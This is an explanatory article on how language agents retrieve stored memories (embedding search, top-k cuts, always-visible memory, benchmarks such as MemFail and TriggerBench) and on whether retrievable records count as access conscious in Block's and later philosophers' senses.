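# Retrieval queries and access to stored memory in language agents

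## How stored text reaches a language agent's model

A language agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and reads their results. In the usual design, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe it in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, a larger program surrounds the model, records the agent's observations, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and feeds them to the model when the agent has to act. An agent that works for weeks accumulates far more text than its model can read at once, so designers keep most of it outside the model and have the agent retrieve pieces of it by searching.

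This makes it unclear what an agent has access to. A record is *stored* if it is present in memory, whether or not anything would retrieve it. It is *accessible* if the agent can bring it into use from its present situation, and *accessed* once the agent uses it in reasoning, action or report. There is disagreement about what accessibility requires, and the hard case is a record that is intact in a database but would not be returned by any search the agent would run. Philosophers have studied access in connection with consciousness, and psychologists have studied the same gap between storage and recall in people.

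A model's *context window* is the text it can read while producing its next output. According to Letta's *Agent memory & architecture*, part of the manual for a platform for building agents, the window typically holds the agent's standing instructions, some blocks of permanent information, and the most recent messages. Older messages and long-term notes are kept outside the window in an *external store*, meaning files or a database. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers one of the simplest versions, a folder of text files. The model can only access the folder by outputting a request to read or write a file. The developer's application carries out the request, and the result is added to the window as text.

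### The path of a record

Google Cloud's *Memory Bank quickstart with ADK* describes two conversations between a driver and a car's voice assistant. In the first, the driver asks the assistant to fix the temperature. A search of the stored memories finds nothing, so the assistant asks what the driver prefers, and the driver says 71 degrees is comfortable. The system then stores the record "I like the temperature 71 degrees". In the second conversation, the driver complains about the temperature, a search finds the record, and the assistant sets 71 degrees without asking. When the driver adds that mornings should be warmer, the system rewrites the record to include the exception.

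After writing a record, the system indexes it by computing a representation that can be searched later. When a *retrieval query* arrives, as either text or a vector, the system scores the stored records against it, ranks them, and keeps only the best few. It inserts those into the context window for the model to use, though the model may not use them.

Agents commonly compare a query with stored records in two ways. Keyword matching scores a record by the words it shares with the query, usually giving rare words more weight. Embedding matching first uses a separate neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. Microsoft's sample code, for example, uses 1,536 numbers per text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. Google's *Memory* describes both kinds of search in the company's toolkit for building agents,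 with a simple keyword version for prototypes and a semantic one, Memory Bank, for products.

Memory Bank ranks records by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their embeddings and the query's, nearest first, and returns three unless the developer asks for another number, according to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*. Engineers call this number *k*, and the rule a top-k cut. Some systems add other considerations to the score. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town, and these rank each entry in memory by a weighted sum:

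score = w₁ × importance + w₂ × recency + w₃ × relevance to the present circumstance

The model assigns the importance score when it records the entry, before anyone knows how the entry will be used. The agent considers only the entries that rank highly enough, whatever the weights.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the store holds four records about a user, one of which is "the user keeps a cat". On one occasion the user asks, "does the user keep a cat?", phrased in the third person to stay close to the record's wording. On another, the user asks, "would lilies make a good centrepiece?" Many lilies are toxic to cats, so the answer to the second question should take the cat into account. That question comes from *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made of such cases.

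The two-dimensional vectors below are pure invention. Read the first number as "how much this is about animals" and the second as "how much this is about tables, dinners and flowers". A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂²)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Give the cat record the vector (4, 1), the direct question (5, 1) and the lily request (1, 5). Then:

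- cat record and direct question: (4×5 + 1×1) / (√17 × √26) = 21 / 21.02 = 0.999
- cat record and lily request: (4×1 + 1×5) / (√17 × √26) = 9 / 21.02 = 0.428

Here are all four records:

| Record | Invented vector | Cosine with the direct question | Cosine with the lily request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps a cat | (4, 1) | 0.999 | 0.428 |
| The user is hosting a dinner on Saturday | (2, 4) | 0.614 | 0.965 |
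| The user's table seats eight | (1, 3) | 0.496 | 0.992 |
| The user likes white tablecloths | (1, 4) | 0.428 | 0.999 |

With k = 3, the direct question retrieves the cat record first. The lily request retrieves the records about the tablecloths, the table and the dinner, but not the cat. Euclidean distance gives the same result. The cat record is at distance 1 from the direct question but at distance 5 from the lily request, farther from that request than any other record. Keyword matching also misses the cat record, because the only word it shares with the lily request is "a".

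Raising k to 4 would retrieve the record about the cat, but only because this store is tiny. After a year of use, hundreds of records about dinners and furniture might rank ahead of it. A real embedding would probably put lilies and cats a little closer together than this toy example does, because the text that such networks learn from includes warnings about the two.

The cat is relevant because of a general fact about lilies that appears in neither text. We can call this *bridging knowledge*. The language model very likely has it, but the model is used only after the search has finished, as Li and colleagues point out, and by then the search has already excluded the cat record.

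The model's own knowledge of lilies is also stored, in a sense, in its *weights*, the numbers that training fixes and the model uses to compute every output. Unlike database records, the weights are not divided into items that a search could rank, and they affect the output without being fetched into the context window. A model may still fail to produce something it learned in training, which raises separate questions about access, but a missing or poorly chosen query is not the cause.

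### Who writes the query

Many deployed systems use the user's own words as the query, as the toy example did. Microsoft's search component for agents, by default, runs a search before each invocation of the agent and uses the incoming message as the query. The newer version of Microsoft's framework keeps that default and also lets the component keep a short rolling window of recent conversation, which is six messages in the sample code. Google's toolkit has an equivalent called "preload memory", which, according to Google's *Class PreloadMemoryTool*, runs automatically for every request to the model and cannot be called by the model. For Memory Bank, Google Cloud suggests using the user's last message as the query. A search therefore always runs, but what it looks for depends entirely on the user's wording.

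Alternatively, the model can write the query itself, as Claude does when it searches past conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, which are requests that the model issues and the surrounding software executes. The searches use retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching text by search and adding it to the model's context before it answers. The model sees the results, so it can search again with different words.

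A model that receives the lily request, and reflects that lilies are dangerous to some pets, can search for "does the user have any pets?" That query would be close to the direct question in the toy example, and the cat record would rank first. The model can therefore use the bridging knowledge before the search instead of after it. But it has to make the connection without having seen the cat record, and nothing in the request suggests that the past matters. Anthropic's sample prompts for the feature all refer explicitly to earlier conversations ("Let's continue where we left off with [project]").

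Some stored text reaches the model without a query. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, along with notes that Claude has written for itself. Anthropic advises developers to limit the file to facts that should hold in every session, such as build commands and naming conventions. Letta's agents have "memory blocks", which the software places at the start of the prompt on every turn. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes them as "always visible - no retrieval needed". If a block contains "the user keeps a cat", the model reads it together with the question about lilies, regardless of how similar their embeddings are.

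This *always-visible memory* takes up space in the context window. Letta gives each block a size limit, 5,000 characters in its examples. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines for a CLAUDE.md file, because longer files take up more of the window and Claude follows them less reliably. According to the same manual, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes Claude writes for itself. A person or program has to choose what goes in before knowing what the user will bring up.

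Products often mix the designs. Letta's agents combine the visible blocks with two searchable stores, one for old messages and one for long-term notes. Cloudflare, which runs a cloud platform for agents, describes a searchable store that leaves a short summary in the prompt, such as "42 entries indexed". The model can then see that there are entries to search, but not what they contain. Memory Bank returns every record about a user if the developer leaves out the search parameters, which makes everything visible if the store is small enough.

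### Where the path can fail

A record can fail to affect the model's output in four ways. The system may never have stored it, the system may not send a query, the query may not match the record, or the model may not use the record once it is in the context window.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for telling failures of this kind apart. It divides a memory system into three operations, summarising a conversation, storing the summary and retrieving from the store, each with its own type of failure. A fourth type, reasoning failure, covers cases in which the right record reached the model but the answer was still wrong. The test feeds a system short texts in separate conversations, passes a question to its retrieval function, and gives the top k records to a model (gpt-5-mini) to answer from. The same model then examines everything in the store and everything retrieved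 to find the step at which the needed information was lost. On 100 examples that people had also graded, it identified the right type of error 98.4% of the time.

Sometimes a policy keeps information out of memory. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health or religion to its memory, so it might well not record a passing remark about an allergy. Anthropic excludes some information, such as immigration status, even when the user asks Claude to save it. In Garg and colleagues' results, partial loss was more common than a complete failure to store a fact. One of their test facts was that a character named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher. The system stored separate records that he builds them and that he charts his motivation, but it lost the threshold, so the model could not answer a question about a day when his motivation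 was 5. Of the four systems they tested, only Mem0 often failed to store a fact at all, mostly with long texts.

MemFail has no category for a missing query because its test program runs a search for every question. A query can't be missing where the software searches automatically either, but it can be where the model decides whether to search. In Google's sample code, the developer tells the agent to use its memory tool "if the answer might be in past conversations", and a model could reasonably judge that the answer to a question about centrepieces is not there. Letta's developers have evidently met the problem. Letta's *Best Practices* recommends that, if an agent forgets to use its archive, the developer should first try better instructions and then a rule that forces a search at the start of each turn, although the model still chooses the words of the query.

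Even when an agent issues a query, the search may still miss the record it needs, and several of MemFail's results concern such failures. In one task the system receives a chain of facts one at a time: a speaker's morning espresso always leads to a phone call to their mother, the call leads to plans for a day trip, and so on to packing snacks and taking scenic photos. The system is then asked what the speaker ends up doing after the espresso. The last fact in the chain shares nothing with the question, and Garg and colleagues found that most errors on this task were retrieval failures. The lilies example is similar, but nothing in that user's store connects a centrepiece to a cat. Here the missing links are in other records, so an agent could follow them by searching repeatedly.

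Garg and colleagues also tested a plain baseline that stores every conversation word for word, so nothing is lost at storage, and retrieves by cosine similarity. It did best where the other systems' summaries had dropped details. It did worst on the espresso chains and on questions that need several records, such as which of three kinds of hat to pack for mixed weather. The model could therefore still miss records it needed even though everything had been stored. Retrieving more records helped with the hat questions but did little elsewhere, and giving the memory systems a stronger internal model hardly improved their results. Language models generated all the test material, and Garg and colleagues use the scores to diagnose particular weaknesses, not to predict how these products perform in use.

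Finally, a record may reach the model without affecting its answer. Reasoning failures were rare in MemFail and did not become noticeably more common as k rose from 5 to 20, except when a question named a person who was not in the store. In those cases, the model sometimes admitted that it did not remember the person but then answered using someone else's habits. However, a typical MemFail question asks for exactly what the record contains, which makes the record easy to use. Anthropic is more cautious about Claude Code, where a line in CLAUDE.md may be only indirectly relevant to the work. It says Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration", and a developer who needs to block an action regardless of what Claude decides has to use a separate mechanism.

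## What access consciousness requires: disposed, poised or broadcast

When a search misses the record about the cat, the record stays in the store, and a better query would still find it. Whether the agent has access to it in the meantime depends on what access is. Philosophers have argued about a closely related notion since the 1990s, when Ned Block pointed out that people use the word "consciousness" for different things. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, such as the taste of coffee or a feeling of pain. *Access consciousness* concerns what someone can do with a piece of information. Block thinks that, at least in principle, one can occur without the other, so knowing what an agent can access doesn't settle whether it feels anything.

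### Block's 1995 definition

According to Block (1995), in *Confusion about consciousness*, a state is access conscious if, in virtue of someone's being in it, a representation of its content is:

1. "poised for use as a premise in reasoning",
2. poised for the rational control of action, and
3. poised for the rational control of speech.

Meeting all three conditions is enough for a state to be access-conscious, but not all of them are necessary. Block does not require the condition about speech because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, although he thinks what someone can report is often the best practical guide to access consciousness. The standard for "rational" is low, since a creature that reasons badly from a representation still reasons from it.

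The word is meant to exclude cases like blindsight. People with this condition have damage in the part of the brain that handles the first stage of vision, and they say they see nothing in one area of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes an X or an O there and makes them guess which it was, they often guess correctly. Block denies that they have access to the X, because they can't use it as a premise until they have heard their own guess, and a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. He then imagines a "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that the thought "there's an X" comes to him without anyone asking. Such a patient, who apparently doesn't exist, would have access, which Block grades as medium, compared with poor for the real patient.

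An agent that receives the cat record only when a user asks about cats is a little like the real patient, because both depend on someone else's question. An agent that thinks to search for pets is a little like the imagined patient. The comparison is imperfect because the real patient gets a guess that he has no confidence in, whereas the first agent gets a plain sentence that it can quote and reason from.

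Block explains "poised" as "ready and waiting", and adds that to be poised to attack is to be on the verge of attacking. This is stronger than having a *disposition*, which only requires that something would happen under some condition, as sugar would dissolve if someone put it in water. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, gives the example of seeing a Tintin book on the floor beside him. Seeing it disposes him to reach for it if he wants it, and to say that it is there if someone asks, but he can see it without being on the verge of reaching for it. Almost every belief, intention and perception brings dispositions of this sort, so if being disposed were enough, almost every mental state would be access conscious.

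Block had stored knowledge in mind when he chose the word "poised". The philosopher Jennifer Church suggested "accessible" instead. Block answered that many people learned at school that the sun is 93 million miles away and have believed it ever since, without thinking of it for years. Such a belief is accessible but dormant, and he did not want to count it as access conscious.

Block excluded dormant beliefs because he wanted a notion of access that tracks experience as closely as possible, so that any mismatch he found between the two would be a discovery and not a trivial result of his definitions. Someone who only wants to know what information an agent can use doesn't share that aim, and so has less reason to exclude them. Block himself says there is "no right or wrong here" in the choice between notions of access.

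The phrase "in virtue of" also matters for stored records. If an unconscious memory causes a conscious thought with the same content, and the person reasons from the thought, Block would count the thought as access conscious but not the memory, because the memory's content became usable only through the thought. He admits that he has no full analysis of "in virtue of", but he needs the phrase to exclude such cases, or any unconscious state that has a conscious effect with the same content would qualify.

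### Thoughts that are ready but unconscious

The philosopher Tyler Burge accepts that access-conscious states have to be poised, but he objects that even being poised is not enough. In a passage that Stoljar quotes, Burge describes imagining a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind is also working on philosophy. The rest of his reasoning may be able to draw freely on the philosophical thoughts, and he could become conscious of them whenever he liked, but until he does, he is unconscious of them. If the case is possible, a thought can be poised without being conscious in any sense.

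Stoljar reads the 1995 definition as stating only what is necessary for access consciousness, and he is puzzled that Block took Burge's case to be such a serious problem. But Block says in the paper that the three conditions are together sufficient, and Burge's case is a counterexample to that claim. One might reply on Block's behalf that thoughts someone could call up at any moment are not yet on the verge of being used. That reply needs an account of what puts a thought on the verge of being used, and the definition doesn't contain one.

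Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, a commentary published alongside Block's paper, accept the definition and ask what explains a state's being poised. It is natural to explain a disposition by a more intrinsic property, as sugar's chemistry explains why it dissolves. They think the common-sense answer is that a pain in the leg is poised to control what the person does because it is felt. They extend this to beliefs, since Block allows that thoughts can be phenomenally conscious too. If they are right, experience is the basis of access, and we should expect to find experience without access where some connection is broken, but not access without experience.

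Block replied that the same thought can be accessible at one time and not at another, depending on the whole system and the available pathways. The same is true of stored records. Whether a search returns the cat record depends on the query, how many results the system keeps and what else is in the store, and nothing intrinsic to the record determines the outcome. As the store fills up, a search that used to return the record can stop returning it. We can also fully explain why a search returns a record by citing the embeddings and the ranking rule, without mentioning experience. This shows that a record can be retrievable without an experience to ground that disposition, but it doesn't refute Atkinson and Davies, who were describing people.

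### From "poised" to "broadcast"

By Stoljar's account, Block dropped "poised" in 1997. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, an abridged and revised version of his 1995 paper, Block explains that he changed the definition because experience is *occurrent*, meaning that it is actually going on, while his old definition made access a matter of what could happen. He now thought it was a "category mistake" to treat a disposition as the information-processing counterpart of experience. On the new definition, a representation is access conscious if it is "broadcast for free use" in the person's reasoning and in directly and rationally guiding what they do and say.

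Block gives the example of a person who is deep in conversation and realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. In his view, the person experienced the noise all along, but the representation of it was broadcast only at noon. He adds that being available for use is not enough for access consciousness.

David Chalmers proposed a dispositional definition of access consciousness as direct availability for global control. In *Availability*, Chalmers (1997) says that this requires information to be accessible, not actually accessed. He applies the definition to an experiment by George Sperling in which people saw a square of nine letters and could report only three. Chalmers finds it plausible that all nine letters were available until accessing some of them made the others unavailable.

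Block compares the letters in the same experiment to swimmers in a race that only one can win. Each swimmer may be poised to win, but they are not poised to win together. Similarly, when a retrieval system returns three records per search, many records might each be returned by some query, but no single search returns them all. An agent could therefore have access to each stored record individually but not to all of them together. If it needed four records at once to notice that they conflict, it would have to search more than once and keep the earlier results in its context window.

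Stoljar argues that the new definition has the same problem as the old one. Broadcasting may be an occurrence, but whether a representation is broadcast *for free use* depends on what other systems could do with it. Burge's philosophical thoughts might be broadcast in that sense while he is imagining Salisbury. Block could answer that some system must actually be using the representation. But people sometimes work on a problem for weeks before the solution pops into their head, which suggests that the background thoughts were being used too.

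This is a fair objection to the wording, but it is less clear that it works against the theory Block took the word from. On that theory, a representation has to reach particular systems in a particular way, and thoughts that stay in the background may never have reached them.

Stoljar's own definition brings back "poised" and adds attention. A state is access conscious if it is poised for the person's use in rational thought and action, the person is attending to its content, and it is poised *because* the person is attending. He describes attention as always directed at something the person already sees, believes, intends or otherwise has in mind. It comes in degrees, need not be voluntary, and normally makes people more likely to do what they were already disposed to do. With enough attention to the Tintin book, he goes from being disposed to reach for it to being poised to reach for it.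 The person imagining Salisbury could easily turn to philosophy but hasn't, so the philosophical thoughts aren't access conscious.

Stoljar does not define access consciousness as attention alone, because he thinks someone might attend very slightly to a thing and still see it unconsciously. He takes being poised to mark the point at which there is enough attention. Others might object that attention isn't necessary, since William James described a state of blank reverie in which the eyes are fixed on nothing and attention is dispersed, yet the person is surely conscious. Stoljar answers that this shows at most that there can be experience without attention, which his definition allows. By attention he means something a person does, as opposed to a process in some component of the mind, so the mechanism called "attention" in a language model would not meet his condition merely by having the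 name.

Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Consciousness*, avoids the dispute by distinguishing two properties. A state has *occurrent* access consciousness when it is actually causing high-level cognitive states, such as judgements or decisions. It has *dispositional* access consciousness when it is poised to cause them. Hill is willing to call both properties forms of consciousness, and he argues separately that experience doesn't depend on either. He also reports that Block has since loosened his definition considerably to cover representations available to a broad range of higher processes, including planning, reporting and forming memories.

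The cat record is clearly not occurrently access conscious while it is in the store. The disagreement is about whether it is dispositionally access conscious.

### Global workspace theory and stored information

The word "broadcast" comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain it, the mind contains many specialised modules, such as those for vision or movement, that work in parallel, and one shared workspace with limited capacity. The modules produce far more information than the workspace can take, so representations compete to enter. The workspace combines and manipulates those that get in and sends the results back to the modules. According to the theory, information is conscious when it is in the workspace.

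Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which two things compete. If each eye is shown a different picture, people see first one and then the other, never a stable mixture. If two pictures follow each other quickly, people who attend to the first often don't consciously see the second. Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists developed a version of the theory that adds a mechanism called *ignition*, in which one representation suddenly comes to dominate the network of neurons that makes up the workspace and suppresses the others.

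Information can be outside the workspace in more than one way. It may be active but unattended, like words from a conversation that someone is ignoring. Those words are still processed, and they can affect how the listener understands an ambiguous word such as "bank" in the conversation they are following. In 2006 Dehaene and colleagues called information *preconscious* when it is active enough to enter the workspace but stays out because attention is elsewhere.

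Other information is stored but inactive. A 1998 paper by Dehaene and colleagues treats long-term memory as one of five main modules connected to the workspace, along with perception, evaluation, attention and movement. Information in long-term memory is therefore a possible source for the workspace, not part of its contents. A 2020 review of the theory, co-written by Dehaene, makes a similar distinction within short-term memory. A person can use attended items to call up further memories or to perform a mental operation such as rotating an image, whereas "activity-silent" items "merely store previously computed states".

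The cat record belongs with the inactive information. During a search, the system scores it against the query along with the other records, so it resembles a competitor that loses. But Baars described a different kind of competition, in which a sufficiently important signal can break through into consciousness even when someone is absorbed in something else. A search that ranks by similarity alone gives the cat record no such route. The risk that the user's cat might be poisoned doesn't raise the record's score, because the score measures only how close the record is to the words about centrepieces. Park and colleagues' agents also take importance into account, but the model sets the importance score before lilies come up.

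### Where a language agent's workspace would be

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use workspace theory to ask whether language agents could be phenomenally conscious. They reduce the theory to four conditions. First, a system needs modules that work in parallel. Second, the modules' representations must compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both signal strength and the workspace's current state must influence which ones enter. Third, the workspace must maintain and manipulate its contents in ways that make them more coherent. Fourth, it must broadcast the results back to enough of the modules.

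In Park and colleagues' agents, the part most like a workspace is the *memory stream*, the file that holds each agent's observations, beliefs and plans. It is connected to both perception and action, and the agents revise its contents by drawing inferences from them. But everything an agent observes enters the stream, so observations don't compete for entry. The closest thing to a bottleneck comes at retrieval, when a function selects which entries reach the language model. It is also unclear whether these agents have separate modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that workspace theory gives no good reason to think the agents are conscious.

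They then describe a redesigned agent that they think would qualify, and which engineers could build with existing technology. It has three modules, one for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. A function periodically picks 50 representations as candidates for the workspace. These are the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on a formula much like the one Park and colleagues' agents use for retrieval. Another function can discard representations that are no longer needed in the workspace.

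The two designs would treat a belief about the user's cat very differently. In the original agent, the belief is already in the memory stream, which is the nearest thing to a workspace, but it is not broadcast until the retrieval function selects it. In the redesigned agent, it is in the belief module, outside the workspace, and has to compete for one of the 40 places. Yet both agents could rank the belief by the same formula, and both could fail to retrieve it when asked about lilies. We therefore learn more about whether the belief will be used from its ranking than from the location of the workspace.

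Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is uncontroversial that an agent meeting their four conditions would have access consciousness. That claim is about the agent as a whole, and it doesn't imply that all of its stored beliefs are access conscious. They describe access consciousness as a matter of degree, where a state is access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. By that standard, a belief that ranks 41st might have some access consciousness without being in the workspace.

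The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that workspace theory can settle whether an AI system is conscious, and the state of the theory gives his doubt some support. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review several published lists of conditions for having a workspace and find that they differ. One list requires a workspace of limited capacity, and another requires a set of modules that changes over time. They use thought experiments to reject both requirements. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not become unconscious, so a conscious system could have a very large workspace. Readers with different intuitions could draw the line elsewhere, and the experiments on human vision don't show which features of the human workspace an artificial one would have to copy. These problems concern experience, whereas a developer can find out whether an agent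 can use the cat record by sending the lily request and looking at what the search returns.

### Is a retrievable record already access conscious?

Here is an argument that the cat record is access conscious before anyone searches for it:

1. The record is one of the agent's own states, as a belief is a state of a person.
2. The agent can issue a query that would return it, such as "does the user have any pets?"
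3. If the agent can issue such a query, the content of the record is ready for use in reasoning, action and speech.
4. A state whose content is ready for such use is access conscious.
5. Therefore the record is access conscious, whether or not the agent issues the query.

The claim that the record is the agent's own state is controversial, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view supports it. They hold that a stored sentence counts as an agent's belief if the architecture makes it feed into the agent's plans as beliefs do. Some theories similarly hold that a person's mental representation counts as a belief because of what it does in the person's thinking.

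The software copies the record's text into the context window, and the model reasons from this copy without ever reading the database. So the record itself doesn't necessarily become usable. This is very close to the case in which Block refused to count a state as access conscious because its content became usable only through another state. On his 1995 definition, the copy might be access conscious, but the record would not be. Someone who thinks the record is access conscious could reply that the record and the copy are one belief in two places. Block would probably reject this, since human recall presumably also turns a dormant belief into an active thought, and he deliberately excluded dormant beliefs.

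Examples from other kinds of store make the argument look stronger than it is. In *Consciousness by the lights of logic and commonsense*, the philosopher Bringsjord (1997) pointed out that a database program on his laptop already met Block's conditions. The program stored logical formulas and used them as premises in deductions, which controlled both what it did and the text it produced. Since nobody thinks that a laptop is conscious, he concluded that we should drop the term "access consciousness" and simply describe the information processing. Whatever we call the property, Bringsjord's program reasoned directly from the formulas it stored, whereas a language agent reasons from what a search has retrieved from its store.

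Whether the agent can issue a suitable query depends partly on the design. If the software searches with the user's latest message and the model has no search tool, the agent can't issue one, and the argument fails for that agent at the second step. If the model writes its own queries, it can output any string of words, including the query about pets, but in that sense it can retrieve almost anything in the store. Stoljar illustrates the ambiguity of "can" and "able" with a drug enforcement officer who enters a suspect's house without knowing where the drugs are. The officer is able to find them in the sense that he can if he makes the suspect tell him, but unable in the sense that he can't if he doesn't ask. An agent that has not thought of pets can find the cat record only in the sense that the officer can find the drugs before he has asked.

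The two remaining steps both use the word "ready", and the argument is valid only if the word has the same meaning in both. The table covers each possible meaning.

| Meaning of "ready" | Is the cat record ready during the lily request, before any search for pets? | Is being ready enough for access consciousness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disposed to be used | Yes. The model would use it if a suitable query were sent | No. Almost every belief would qualify |
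| Poised, as in the 1995 definition | No. Nothing is about to retrieve it | Yes by that definition, though Burge's case counts against it |
| Broadcast for free use | No. It has not been sent to the model | Yes by that definition |
| Poised because of attention | No. The agent is not attending to the user's pets | Yes by that definition |
| Directly available for control | Only if something one search away is directly available | Yes by that definition |

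The record is "ready" only in the sense of being disposed, which is not enough for access consciousness. Being poised or broadcast may well be enough, but the record is neither. Hill's dispositional form of access consciousness doesn't change this, because he also defines it with the word "poised".

The record would count as poised if the user had asked "does the user keep a cat?" In a system that searches automatically, that message triggers a search that is bound to return the record, so the record is briefly on the verge of use. A record can therefore be poised relative to one question and not to another, even though the store hasn't changed.

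The argument is strongest under the last meaning in the table, which is a defensible one. Chalmers requires only availability, and according to Hill, so does Block's recent definition. A defender can also point out that people have to retrieve information too. If the capital of France is available to someone who can name it when asked, it seems arbitrary to deny that a record is available to an agent that can retrieve it with one tool call. Block excluded dormant beliefs because they would spoil the match with experience, but that is no objection for someone who isn't interested in experience.

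But the person in this comparison has been asked about the capital of France, while the agent has not been asked about the cat. To count the record as available during the lily request, the defender has to say it is enough that the agent *could* send a query that returns it, even if nothing in the situation would lead the agent to do so. If the model can write any query, every record that some query would return is always available, and "available" means little more than "stored and indexed".

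## Whether text in the context window has been accessed

Suppose the search does return the cat record, and the software puts "the user keeps a cat" into the context window next to the question about lilies. Even then, the record counts as accessed only once the agent uses it in reasoning, action or report, and a model can have a sentence in its window and still answer as if it weren't there.

### What attention can reach

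The argument for stopping at the window is that a language model can draw on all the text in it. A model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that this gives a model lossless access to its earlier context, whereas human working memory is small and fades within seconds. Dehaene and Naccache, in their commentary on that paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, likewise write that all past tokens are "equally and jointly available" to attention, however far back they are. A top-k cut therefore cannot exclude the cat record once it is in the window.

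However, attention is itself a kind of search. To process a token, the model computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for each token up to that point. Tokens with higher scores contribute more. In the standard design, a token with score sᵢ gets the weight

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less weight for each token. For example, suppose the word "cat" in the record scores 12 when the user asks about cats and 3 when the user asks about lilies, and every other token scores 0.

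| Other tokens in the window | Weight of "cat", direct question | Weight of "cat", lily request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 61.9% | 0.02% |

With 100,000 other tokens, the direct question still draws mostly on the record, while the lily request draws almost nothing from it. Real models are less limited because they make many such comparisons in each layer, and the queries in later layers depend on what earlier layers computed. A model might connect lilies with poisoned cats in one layer and look for a pet in a later one. Bridging knowledge can therefore help a model find a record in its window, but it can't help an automatic search of the external store.

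### Records that nobody asks about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, measured how often models make use of earlier text when nobody asks about it, an ability that psychologists call prospective memory in people. In one of their examples, a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, the conversation moves on to other things, and then the user writes "I've arrived." A helpful assistant would mention the cello. (The cellist Yo-Yo Ma really did leave his in a taxi in 1999.)

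Zhang and colleagues call the early statement the constraint and the last message the trigger. The user doesn't ask for a reminder. The researchers wrote 82 scenarios by hand and used a language model to produce more, for a total of 488. The scenarios involve objects, deadlines, rules the user has set, tasks the user has put aside, or security checks a programmer has temporarily switched off. Each scenario had to pass two tests. A strong model had to give the right warning when it saw only the constraint and the trigger, and the trigger alone had to produce no such warning. Because of the second test, a warning is good evidence that the model used the earlier text.

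For most scenarios they also built a matched test with the same dialogue and a direct question at the end, such as "Where is the cello located?" GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, even with 100,000 tokens of dialogue. It gave unprompted warnings over 90% of the time when it saw only the constraint and the trigger, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. For a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering, the rate fell from 96% to 44%. If text only had to be in the window for a model to use it, the unprompted warnings should have held up as well as the direct answers.

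The decline depended on how closely the trigger resembled the constraint. In scenarios about rules, the trigger usually repeated words from the constraint, and the model still gave the warning about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens. In scenarios about objects, deadlines and interrupted tasks, more than 94% of triggers shared no content words with the constraint. Zhang and colleagues think the repeated words act as a retrieval cue inside the window. If so, models miss visible text for much the same reason that searches miss stored records, though less often.

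The wording at the start of the dialogue also mattered. When the user added a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget" to the original statement, GPT-4.1's score on objects and other changes of state rose from 57.4% to 100%, and from 31.5% to 80.6% with 40,000 tokens of dialogue. The request didn't describe the trigger, so it can't have worked by making the statement more similar to the trigger. Perhaps the model processes a statement differently when the user indicates that it will matter later.

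GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, did much better. At its high reasoning setting, it gave the right warning for 98.16% of ordinary triggers, and for 92.62% with 40,000 tokens of dialogue. When the last message also contained an unrelated request, its rate was 91.60%, whereas GPT-4o's dropped from 62.91% to 22.34%. Later models may have further narrowed the gap between direct questions and unprompted use.

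But GPT-5.2 also gave many unnecessary warnings. In some dialogues the user had already dealt with the problem, for example by switching a security check back on, so the model should not have mentioned it. GPT-5.2 got only 43.94% of these right, compared with 82.70% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suspect that highly proactive models learn to give reminders whether or not they are needed. It is also possible that GPT-5.2 used the constraint but missed the later turn that cancelled it, or that it used both and judged that an unnecessary reminder does little harm. GPT-4o's better score is equally hard to interpret, since a model that seldom gives warnings will often be correctly silent by chance.

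The study also compared full dialogues with retrieval, using GPT-4.1 to write the answers in each case:

| What GPT-4.1 could read | Ordinary triggers | Triggers with another request | Should stay silent | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full dialogue | 73.36% | 36.68% | 76.82% | 60.00% |
| Past turns found by embedding search | 68.85% | 27.87% | 62.63% | 51.62% |
| A simplified version of Letta's design | 75.20% | 53.89% | 54.67% | 62.29% |

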